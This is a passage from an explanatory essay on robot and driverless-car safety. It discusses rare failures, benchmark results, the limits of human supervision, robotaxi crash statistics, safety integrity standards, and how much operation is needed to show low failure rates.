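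Or's example is a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second toward a pallet. Its stopping distance depends on its speed v, its reaction time τ, its braking deceleration a and a safety margin:

stopping distance = vτ + v²/(2a) + margin

A robot fetching a pallet at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres to stop, given a reaction time of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres. The policy proposes a shortcut through an aisle that is partly hidden by an obstruction. Only 0.8 metres is reliably clear, but an out-of-date map shows free space beyond. A filter for harmful instructions passes the command because fetching a pallet is harmless, and the motor controller accepts the speed because it relies on the same map. If someone is standing in the hidden part of the aisle, the robot may not stop in time.

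An experiment from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, measured what a change of surroundings does to robot arms. They tested vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Their simulated benchmark has 75 tasks in five groups:

- grasping objects by a safe part
- working with a person
- avoiding clutter on a table
- avoiding a human hand that holds an object
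- refusing dangerous instructions

Each group has three levels of difficulty. For the four physical groups, the models trained on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, none of which came from the hardest level. A run fails and ends as soon as the robot breaks a safety rule, and the benchmark also reports how often collisions ended a run.

The best model overall, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 58.0% of runs on the easiest clutter tasks and collided in 2.7%. When Cui and colleagues rearranged the objects, collisions rose to 6.3% but success fell only to 56.3%, so the success rate alone would have shown little change. Unfamiliar objects raised collisions only to 3.3%, and a new background did not raise them.

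These differences are based on few collisions, probably no more than about 20 in any condition. The test shows that a shift can make a robot more dangerous, but not whether the failures were silent, because it did not measure the model's confidence.

### Rewarding the average

Most training maximizes average performance, and a rare disaster barely changes an average. For example, a robot might earn one point for each glass it puts away. A gentle grip succeeds 99.0% of the time. A faster, firmer grip succeeds 99.5% of the time but crushes someone's finger once in 100,000 attempts. The firm grip earns an extra 0.005 points per attempt, so training favours it unless the penalty for a crushed finger exceeds 500 points.

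Even a large enough penalty may have no effect, because a training run of 10,000 attempts has a 90% chance of containing no crushed finger, in which case the penalty never applies. A controller can also learn the wrong aims in training, but this robot would injure people even though its designers rewarded only a harmless task.

Two benchmarks from 2026 show how much damage a success score can miss. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety et al., 2026) gives the robot and every simulated object a health score that starts at 100 and falls when force, heat, cold or liquid exceeds a limit set for that object. Most of its 32 household tasks offer an easy shortcut that risks damage. Balaji and colleagues ran GR00T, a robot model from NVIDIA, about 30 times on each of several tasks without training it on them first.

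| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
| Move an item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |

People set the damage limits by hand, and "without damage" is a strict standard. These failures are also common, not rare. But a developer who looked only at task completion would see a 92% success rate for the microwave door and have no reason to suspect a problem. That score would certainly not reveal damage that occurs once in a million runs.

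*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on existing benchmarks. Fifteen models succeeded in more than 90% of tabletop tasks, yet each broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of its runs. Some of these violations are minor, because the rules forbid moving a neighbouring object by more than 5 millimetres as well as contact forces above 200 newtons. Fan and colleagues therefore also score how far each run exceeds a limit, which distinguishes a contact of 201 newtons from one of 500.

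Changing the objective can help a great deal. Balaji and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the task reward in proportion to the damage done:

reward = task reward − w × (mechanical + thermal + fluid damage)

The weight w sets how much damage matters compared with finishing the task. A policy trained from scratch to place a plate almost never did so safely when it learned from the task reward alone, but it did so in more than 80% of runs with the damage penalty. The gain was smaller when an existing policy was adjusted for shelving a cereal box, where safe completion rose from 13% to 33%.

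Another approach, tested on a real robot arm, removed damaging demonstrations from the training data. Over 20 trials, the arm behaved unsafely in 15%, compared with 75% for a policy trained without damage feedback, and it completed slightly more tasks. Both approaches had many examples of damage to learn from, but they would have far fewer for a one-in-100,000 accident.

### A reactor controller with no severe failures

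The strongest evidence that more data can remove rare failures comes from a simulated nuclear reactor. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to change the reactor's power. The model receives the current power and a target, then writes a six-number command that sets the position, starting time and speed for each of two banks of control rods. The rods absorb neutrons, so moving them further in lowers the power. A simulator carries out the command and reports the final power.

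The team trained versions of the controller on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulated scenarios and tested each in 2,000 new runs. They counted a run as a severe failure if the final power missed the target by more than 10%.

| Training scenarios | Within 1% of target | Within 5% of target | Severe failures in 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 771 |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 89 |
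| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 0 |

The lack of severe failures with the largest training set is good evidence of a large improvement. If severe failures had kept falling at the same pace as in the first step, about ten would have been expected, and seeing none would have been very unlikely. Progress therefore probably sped up.

Finding no severe failures in 2,000 runs does not show that they are impossible, even in the simulator, because that result is compatible with a true rate of about one in 670. The result also depends on the error limit that defines a severe failure. The 99th percentile error was 7.22%, so about 20 runs missed the target by at least that much and would have counted as severe failures under a 7% limit.

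Most of the remaining errors came from one manoeuvre, moving both rod banks at the same time. The version with the most data did this in only 75 runs and landed within 5% of the target in 23 of them (31%). The version trained on 10,000 scenarios, a tenth as many, succeeded in 23 of 113 (20%). The extra data did eliminate the severe failures. The manoeuvre needs precise timing, and small errors have large effects. Rarity in the data does not explain the difficulty, since about 30% of the training scenarios used this manoeuvre.

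Severe failures also returned when the task became broader. Lee and colleagues trained another version on 100,000 scenarios split between two starting positions of the rods. It kept 99.9% of runs within 10% of the target from the original position, but only 98.2% from the new one. That is about 36 severe failures in 2,000 runs, and the largest error was 21.2%. Part of the difference arises because fine control is physically harder from the new position.

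The test covered a single command from a known starting state, with every sensor and motor working. The controller received no feedback from the reactor during the command, so it could not correct itself. Lee and colleagues write that their results do not establish safety in a real plant, where the controller would have to handle sensor faults and worn equipment. Any error in the simulator's physics would affect both training and testing, so the test could not reveal it.

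### Will more data and larger models remove the tail?

The reactor result is a good argument for scale, because severe failures fell from 39% of runs to none that the test could detect, without any explicit reward for safety. Broader training seems to help robots too. On the hardest tasks with a human hand in the way, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of runs, compared with 0.7% for its predecessor π0, after both were trained on the same demonstrations. Cui and colleagues credit the newer model's wider training, which included internet data, though the models also differ in other ways.

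Models trained on varied data also do more than memorize. When Cui and colleagues removed the obstacles from a table, π0.5 moved straight to its target instead of repeating the detours in its demonstrations. A controller that has learned why a detour is necessary has a better chance of succeeding in situations no one has demonstrated.

Large fleets also collect more examples of rare events. An event that happens once in 10 million miles would occur about 20 times in the 200 million driverless miles that Waymo reports. Developers can pick out these events and train on them, as Liu and Feng suggest, or recreate them thousands of times in simulation.

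But the gains from data vary widely. On the tasks with a human hand, Cui and colleagues increased π0.5's demonstrations tenfold, from 50 per task to 500, and collisions fell from 12.7% to 10.0%. At that rate, reaching one collision in a thousand runs would take about 19 more tenfold increases. Even this improvement may be due to chance, since under the benchmark's standard protocol of 150 runs it is a drop from 19 collisions to 15. A conventional motion planner given the exact position of everything had no collisions, so the tasks could be done without any.

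The two experiments differ in how well the training data covered the test. The reactor controller works with a few numbers, and its test scenarios came from the same source as its training scenarios. The robot had to interpret camera images and avoid hands in postures that were missing from its demonstrations. Adding training data seems to help much more when it covers the situations that cause failures than when it resembles what the controller has already seen. This is also why the expert's extra laps in the kart game did not help.

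A more capable model may also be no safer if its training rewards only success. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, GR00T N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than the older OpenVLA-7B, but it followed all the safety rules in 72.0% of runs, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA-7B. When they trained π0.5 further using safety labels, its share of safe runs on one set of tasks rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, which still left a violation in about one run in eleven.

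A larger fleet collects more data, but it also drives more miles, so its total number of failures may not fall. If ten times as many cars collect ten times as much data, and that data cuts the failure rate per mile to a tenth, the fleet has as many failures a year as before. The total falls only if the failure rate drops by a larger factor than the fleet grows.

None of these experiments shows a failure rate reaching zero, and how hard it is to get close depends on where the data comes from. If a controller fails once in 670 attempts, the highest rate consistent with the reactor test, and doubling its data halves that rate, it would need about 1,500 times as much data to reach one failure in a million. For the reactor, that would be 150 million simulated scenarios, which a computer could generate. For driving, it would be 300 billion miles, 1,500 times Waymo's total.

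## What changes when no person checks the machine's actions?

Developers have usually dealt with the failures that remain after training by having a person watch the machine. This human check works as a filter. It stops a failure only if the person notices it, decides on the right response and acts before the harm occurs:

rate of harm that gets past = failure rate × (1 − chance of noticing × chance of deciding correctly × chance of acting in time)

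Suppose a test car fails once every 100,000 miles in a way that would cause harm if nobody stepped in. Its safety driver notices 80% of these failures, chooses the right response to 95% of the ones noticed, and acts in time in 90% of the cases where the response is right. The driver therefore prevents about 68% of the harm, and harm occurs about once every 316,000 miles. Without the driver, harm would be about three times as frequent, even with the same controller.

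### Reaction time and time to impact

The last of the three chances depends mostly on physics. Dividing the stopping distance by the speed, and leaving out the safety margin, gives the warning a person needs to prevent a collision:

time needed = τ + v/(2a)

Here τ is the person's reaction time, v is the machine's speed and a is its braking deceleration. The person succeeds if the time to impact at the current speed is longer than this. The examples below assume braking at 7 metres per second squared for a car and 5 for a robot arm.

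| Situation | Reaction time | Time needed | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 40 mph, 60 m from a pedestrian, driver watching the road | 1.5 s | 2.8 s | 3.4 s |
| Same car, driver looking away until an alert sounds | 2.7 s | 4.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Arm at 1 m/s, 30 cm from a worker, colleague's hand on the stop button | 0.7 s | 0.8 s | 0.3 s |
| Same arm at 0.25 m/s | 0.7 s | 0.7 s | 1.2 s |

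The distracted driver still slows the car from 40 mph to about 28 before it hits the pedestrian, but the colleague beside the fast robot arm can't intervene, however alert, because the arm arrives before they can move a hand.

Even an attentive driver has less time than the table suggests, because a controller that has missed a pedestrian looks just like one that is about to brake. If the car normally brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it would start to slow 53 metres from the pedestrian. A driver who suspects a fault only when the car fails to slow at that point needs 50 metres to stop, which leaves a fifth of a second to spare. Overriding earlier is safer in that instance, but it means interrupting the car many times when nothing is wrong.

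### Four forms of supervision

When a person approves each action beforehand, the machine waits, so the person doesn't have to rush. This suits slow, consequential actions, such as changing a reactor's power. It would be very expensive for the hypothetical warehouse fleet, with its 80 million risky movements a year. At ten seconds each, approvals would occupy more than 100 full-time workers. Each worker would see a bad movement less than once a year, so they would probably start approving by habit. Approval also can't catch failures in carrying out a good plan, such as a gripper slipping.

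A person ready to take over can catch failures that develop over several seconds in plain view, such as a car drifting out of its lane. Sudden swerves and most full-speed movements of a robot arm are too fast for a person to catch. Car safety standards give some credit for a driver who could control a failure, but that credit doesn't apply to a car with nobody aboard.

Remote helpers respond to requests that a machine sends when its controller has low confidence in what to do. Waymo's helpers offer guidance that the car can accept or reject, and they do not steer, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). This arrangement handles blocked roads and confusing signs. It does not catch silent failures, because a controller with high confidence in a wrong action sends no request. A helper can also give a wrong answer, as happened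 in one of the cases where a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus.

Reviewing a machine's actions afterwards is too late to prevent the failure under review, but it may prevent the next one. Reviewers can compare thousands of trips and study near misses that nobody noticed at the time. However, they need a recording and a reason to look at it, and a one-in-a-million failure may hurt someone the first time it happens.

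### Why people supervise reliable machines badly

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the original argument about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask people to check that the automation works. Operators who seldom control the plant by hand lose the skill, yet they have to take over when something unusual happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

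Bainbridge also drew on wartime research into vigilance, which suggested that even motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. In the best-known experiment, from 1948, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer ticking round a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. The jumps came every few minutes on average, but a good controller may go months without a dangerous failure.

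People catch fewer of a machine's failures when they trust it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability caught about a third of the faults it missed, compared with about four fifths for those whose system alternated between good and bad periods.

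Most takeover experiments sound an alert, then measure how quickly and how well the driver resumes control of an automated car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds, with averages in individual experiments ranging from under one second to nearly 20. In a 2013 simulator study, Gold and colleagues found that drivers with less warning decided faster but drove worse afterwards. A silent failure gives no alert, so the driver also has to notice the problem.

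These findings mean that part of the benefit of a better controller can disappear. Suppose a controller improves from one dangerous failure in 10,000 miles to one in 100,000, but its driver, with so little to do, goes from catching 90% of failures to 30%. Harm then falls from once in 100,000 miles to once in about 143,000, so a controller that fails a tenth as often makes the car only about 1.4 times safer.

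The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down. The investigators also blamed Uber for weak oversight and for doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Uber had put two people in each test car but cut this to one some months before the crash. Its managers could have reviewed recordings of operators at work but rarely did. Uber had also limited the car's automatic braking on the assumption that the operator would handle emergencies.

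Ordinary owners now do this job on a much larger scale. Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which require constant supervision, had 236 reported crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). Those counts don't show how many crashes the drivers prevented.

### Failure rates measured with a person aboard

A crash rate measured under supervision describes the machine and the person together. If the person catches a share c of dangerous failures, then:

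controller's own rate = measured rate / (1 − c)

If a car crashes once in 300,000 miles with a driver who catches 90% of its dangerous failures, it would crash once in 30,000 miles without the driver. The fraction of failures that the driver catches is unknown, because a caught failure leaves no crash to count.

Interventions are easier to count, but many prevent no crash. A cautious driver may take over when the car was about to do the right thing. To identify the interventions that did prevent a crash, developers simulate the drive from the recorded moment of takeover, with the controller still driving, and model how other road users would have responded. If the simulated car hits something, they add a crash to the total and estimate its severity.

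*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving with trained operators and a smaller amount without. It reports 18 real collisions or contacts and 29 more that, according to simulation, would have happened if the operator had not stepped in. Counting only the real events would have understated the total by a factor of 2.6. The estimate depends on the simulated road users behaving like real ones. The simulation may include a crash that a real driver would have avoided by swerving, or leave out one that a real driver would have failed to avoid.

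Crash statistics also depend on the rule for attributing crashes to the controller. In June 2026 two US senators wrote to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about Tesla's driver-assistance statistics. According to the letter, Tesla counts a crash only if its system was active in the five seconds before it (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). NHTSA's own reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver grabs the wheel eight seconds before a crash because the car has chosen a dangerous path, Tesla's statistics exclude that crash. The 30-second window would include it, but also includes some crashes that the driver caused after taking over.

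### Tesla's robotaxis with and without monitors

Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying an employee as a safety monitor. Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) was the first to report that Tesla had disclosed 14 crashes to NHTSA by February 2026. Tesla had updated its filing on one crash five months afterward to add an injury and a hospital visit.

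The widely repeated rate of one crash per 57,000 miles comes from dividing an estimated 800,000 miles by those 14 crashes. EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* explains that the mileage estimate extrapolates from a chart in Tesla's accounts, which seemed to show about 700,000 paid miles through November. Yet Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* had put the total through the same month at about 500,000. Even if the 800,000 figure were exact, 14 crashes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 34,000 miles to one in 105,000.

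The crash filings also include cars driving empty, while the chart covers only paid miles. In May 2026 Tesla released descriptions of 17 crashes from July 2025 to March 2026 that it had previously withheld as confidential. At least nine of those crashes happened with no passenger aboard. Adding the unpaid miles would lower the crash rate, but outsiders can't calculate by how much because NHTSA does not require companies to report how far their cars drive or how many they operate.

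The descriptions also changed who appeared to be at fault. *FULL CONTEXT* (Alvarez, 2026) attributed eight of the 17 crashes to other road users, such as a pickup truck that drove into the back of a stationary Tesla. In seven others, the car hit something while the automated system was driving. The objects included a chain across a car park entrance, a trailer hitch and an electrical pole that the car reversed into at 1 mph. In the remaining two, a remote employee was driving.

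Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reports that a monitor was aboard in all 17 crashes. The monitors did not stop the system from making contact in seven of them, mostly at low speed. They may have prevented many other contacts, but the filings don't record those.

The comparison with human drivers is weaker than the headlines suggest. For the average American driver, EVXL gives one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles and cites Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles. When a pedicab clipped a mirror, Tesla had to report it to NHTSA, but few people would report that to the police. Leaving out crashes that others caused would not make the comparison fair unless the same were done for the human drivers.

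Tesla began removing monitors on 22 January 2026, at first from only "a few" cars. According to Electrek's *Tesla 'Robotaxis' are not crashing because they are not running*, only 14 driverless cars were active in June. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) describes filings for June in which other drivers had hit stationary Teslas. With so few cars, a month without causing a crash is weak evidence of safety. A fleet that drove 100,000 miles a month and caused an average of one crash per 100,000 miles would cause none in 37% of months.

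The service then grew quickly. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists driverless operation in six cities in Texas and Florida, while cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had a safety driver. On 3 September Tesla put the Cybercab into service in Austin. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that this car has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger could not take over in an emergency.

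The most recent count, from late November, comes from a newsletter critical of Tesla. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) uses the federal filings to count 19 crashes with a monitor aboard and 24 without one. The 24 crashes occurred over nearly 2 million driverless miles through September.

| | With a monitor, to January 2026 | Driverless, to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
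| Reported crashes | 14 | 24 |
| Miles | about 800,000, estimated from a chart | nearly 2 million |
| Miles per crash | about 57,000 | about 83,000 |

The crash rate per mile did not rise after the monitors left, but this is weak evidence that the monitors were useless. The software had changed, the service had expanded into new cities, and the two mileage figures measure different things. With so few crashes, the driverless rate could be anywhere from about a third of the monitored rate to a third above it. Tesla also chose where to go driverless. Electrek noted that, as of July, the company had not used faster routes without someone in the car.

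Tesla's driverless mileage rose faster than its driverless crashes, although Motorhead argues that safety is getting worse because crashes rose from three a month in early summer to nine in August and six in September. In July Tesla claimed just over 380,000 driverless miles, and by the end of September the total had grown about fivefold. The number of driverless crashes grew less than threefold between the end of July and the end of September.

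Tesla says the service is already safer than human drivers. In July its head of AI said those 380,000 miles had "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). In October the company published its first robotaxi safety report, which covers 3.1 million miles with no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, according to a summary by DoNews (2026, *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告*). Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over that distance.

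At least one federal filing conflicts with the claim of no injuries. In September a driverless car in Dallas hit a pothole at about 29 mph, and a passenger later reported seeking medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists it as a minor injury with hospitalization. Tesla may have left the crash out because its human comparison uses police data. Even two injury crashes would be well below the nine expected from that comparison, and a count that low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The larger doubt is whether nine is the right number to expect for cars that avoided faster roads. The mileage total covers seven cities, apparently including the Bay Area, so it may include miles driven with a safety driver.

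The Cybercab's record is even shorter. It had eight crashes in its first two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, and the two with injuries happened during faster tests with a driver aboard, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*.

### When removing the person reduces harm

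People also cause failures. Tesla's remote employees were driving in five of the 43 robotaxi crashes that Motorhead counted. In four, the car had stopped or could not continue, and the person who took over drove it into something. In one case in Houston, a remote operator trying to get a car out of a dead-end road hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Remote drivers have a narrow view of the scene and a delayed connection. In more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and the robotaxi company Zoox, Motorhead found no crash in which a remote driver was in control.

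A fuller formula therefore includes w, the rate at which the supervisor causes harm:

harm with a check = failure rate × (1 − c) + w

A human supervisor reduces harm only if they prevent more crashes than they cause. The number they prevent is the controller's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures they catch. Suppose a supervisor catches 30% of the failures that would otherwise cause a crash, but causes 0.5 crashes per million miles by intervening wrongly. If the controller fails once every 100,000 miles, the supervisor prevents three crashes per million miles. If it fails only once every million miles, the supervisor prevents 0.3 and still causes 0.5, so the car would be safer without them.

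A person aboard to check the machine can also get hurt. In the most serious of the 17 crashes that Tesla described, an SUV hit the robotaxi from behind, and the only person hurt was the safety monitor. Designers who count on such a person may also leave the machine less able to protect anyone by itself, as Uber did with its braking.

This argument is strongest when the controller is excellent and the supervisor is bored. It is weaker if supervisors mostly cause minor crashes at walking pace and prevent fatal ones, because the formula counts every crash equally. Supervisors also help with common-cause failures. If every robot in the hypothetical warehouse had an attendant with a 30% chance of stopping it, the faulty update would seriously injure about 70 people instead of 100. Attendants who saw the first robots go wrong could also warn the others, which might prevent far more than 30% of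 the injuries.

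## How low must the failure rate be, and how much operation would show it?

Without a person to catch its mistakes, a machine is only as safe as its controller and built-in safeguards. Engineers need to set a target failure rate and run the machine long enough to show that it meets the target. No company could run its machines long enough to show that they meet the strictest targets.

### Where targets come from

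Most failure-rate targets are derived from a level of harm that people will tolerate. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay from the AI research institute MIRI by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, puts the highest risk that well-run oil and gas companies routinely accept from any single source at very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. The average American runs about the same yearly risk of dying in a car crash. People accept more risk when they value the goal enough. NASA, for example, allows a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission.

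Suppose a chemical reactor would overheat once every ten years on average, with a 50% chance of killing one person each time. The expected rate is then 0.05 deaths a year. To reduce that rate to 0.0001, an emergency shutdown system must fail no more than once in 500 demands.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software, sorts such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs). *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011) describes the standard's scope as roughly everything except aircraft electronics and medical equipment. The standard's approach, new in the 1990s, was to measure risk and reduce it until it was acceptable. Engineers had previously tried to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong.

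| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function in constant use | Failures per demand, for a function needed at most once a year |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The reactor's shutdown falls in SIL 2. The hypothetical warehouse robots, which fail about nine times per million hours, would only just reach SIL 1 if every failure counted as dangerous. The standard also bars assessors from assuming that an ordinary controller not built to its rules has fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, however good its record. Independent safeguards have to supply the rest of the risk reduction.

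For cars, engineers use ISO 26262 and rate each hazardous event on three scales:

- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal)
- exposure, from E0 (practically never) to E4 (common in everyday driving)
- controllability, from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm)

If none of the ratings is zero, adding the three digits gives the required level. A total of 10 means level D (the strictest), 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality control.

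A fault that could kill (S3) in everyday driving (E4), but that at least 99% of drivers could handle (C1), has a total of 8, which is level B. In a car with no driver, controllability becomes C3, so the total rises to 10 and the same fault needs level D. The standard lets engineers count the chance that pedestrians and other drivers will get out of the way, but this is a weak basis for a lower rating.

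ISO 26262 limits random hardware failures to 10^-8 per hour at Level D, but it sets no failure rate for software. It covers only malfunctions. When a learned controller misreads a pedestrian while every part works as designed, the companion standard ISO 21448 applies, and the developer must choose an acceptable rate and justify it.

Aviation's target for each possible catastrophic failure is at most one occurrence per billion flight hours, or 10^-9 per hour. Regulators started from a record of about one serious accident per million hours, with about a tenth caused by aircraft systems. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that tenth. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend the target as reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years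 would still have about a 10% chance of experiencing a given failure at least once, and each aircraft has many systems that could cause a catastrophic failure.

Targets for robots are much looser. He et al. give 10^-4 failures per item for robots that handle objects. AGIBOT's factory livestream had about six failures in 64,828 tasks, just under that rate, though the true rate could plausibly have been nearly twice as high.

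### The average human driver as a standard

Driverless cars have no agreed maximum failure rate, so companies usually compare them with human drivers. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, gives the American figures for 2013 as 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

The low death rate of human driving is hard to match. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022) assumes that drivers make 100 decisions a mile and estimates that about one decision in 10 billion is a fatal mistake. Commenters objected that drivers correct most bad decisions before they cause harm, and that road and car designers deserve some of the credit. Both points make the figure a poor measure of human skill, but a driverless car still has to match the death rate.

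Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who wrote *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), has long argued that being safer than the average driver is not enough. The average includes drunk drivers, and alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, according to Kalra and Paddock. If drunk people drive only a small share of the miles, everyone else has about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles. A car 20% safer than the average would have 0.87 deaths over the same distance, about a third more than the rate for sober drivers.

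Koopman also objects that total deaths can fall while risk shifts from one group to another. If a fleet cut deaths from 100 to 80 while pedestrian deaths rose from 15 to 30, fewer people would die overall, but more people who never chose to ride in the cars would be killed. A person who runs a red light and kills someone cannot defend themselves by saying that they drive well on average, and Koopman would hold a computer driver to the same duty of care.

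One reply is that the right comparison depends on whose driving the machine replaces. A commenter on alyssavance's post pointed out that a professional driver replaced by a robotaxi was probably sober, but that cheap robotaxis might also replace many people who would otherwise drive themselves home drunk or tired.

Another reply is that waiting can lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), also from RAND, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled the spread of driverless cars over several decades. In their model, releasing the cars when they were 10% safer than the average driver usually saved more lives than holding them back until they were nearly perfect. Koopman answers that this argument treats the 10% as known, when nobody can measure it at the time of release.

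The replies are a better case for using the average as a minimum than as the whole standard. A regulator could require fewer deaths overall and add separate limits on pedestrian deaths and on behaviour such as running red lights. But each limit would need its own evidence. If pedestrians make up 15 of every 100 deaths, showing that a car is no worse for pedestrians takes almost seven times as many miles as showing that it is no worse overall.

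The human death rate used as a benchmark also changes over time. Americans had 1.73 road deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car 20% safer than drivers that year would have had a higher death rate than drivers had in 2013. Kalra and Paddock attribute much of the improvement to better vehicles. Crash counts are even less certain, because one study they cite estimates that 60% of crashes go unreported.

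### The rule of three

Suppose a machine has run for n hours, miles or tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is λ, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−λn). A high rate would make the record very unlikely, so the record is evidence against it. The usual cut-off is 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n units of operation without a failure. The reactor controller had no severe failures in 2,000 runs, so the upper bound on its severe failure rate was about one in 670.

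With no failures, the bound is 3/n at 95% confidence, 4.6/n at 99%, and 0.7/n at 50%, a level Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components. Failures raise the bound. At 95% confidence, it is 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/n. Calculating that chance would require some belief about the machine's failure rate before the test.

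In the warehouse pilot, ten robots worked for six months, which is five robot-years. If nobody was seriously hurt, the upper bound is 3/5, or 0.6 serious injuries per robot-year. For the full fleet of 1,000 robots, the pilot therefore rules out only rates above 600 serious injuries a year, while the true figure in that example was 0.4 a year.

Applied to the targets above, the rule gives the least operation that could show each one:

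| Target, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 machines running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 (SIL 1) | 300,000 | 12 days |
| 10^-6 (SIL 2) | 3 million | 4 months |
| 10^-7 (SIL 3) | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 10^-8 (SIL 4) | 300 million | 34 years |
| 10^-9 (aviation) | 3 billion | 340 years |

A developer of robots or industrial vehicles could realistically accumulate the operating time in the first two rows. But the rule assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that the test conditions match those of later use and that someone notices every failure. A thousand robots could run for four months in tidy warehouses without a failure, and their safety in a crowded hospital would still be unknown.

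### From 275 million miles to 11 billion

Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to road deaths. Driverless cars would need to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill no more than 1.09 people per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so meeting the same standard for them takes only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

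A fleet that drives hundreds of millions of miles will probably have some deaths, and showing an improvement then takes far longer. If H is the human death rate and λ is the cars' own rate:

miles needed = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of succeeding if the cars really are that good. Showing that cars are 20% safer than people would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same 100 cars. Over that distance the cars would cause about 99 deaths and human drivers about 124. With fewer miles, chance could too easily explain the difference. Dropping the 0.842 cuts the distance to 5 billion miles, but then a fleet that really is 20% safer has only a 50% chance of passing. With the 0.842 included, showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

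Fleets are now larger than the 100 cars in these examples. Waymo reports 200 million driverless miles, which is almost three quarters of 275 million but only about a fiftieth of 11 billion.

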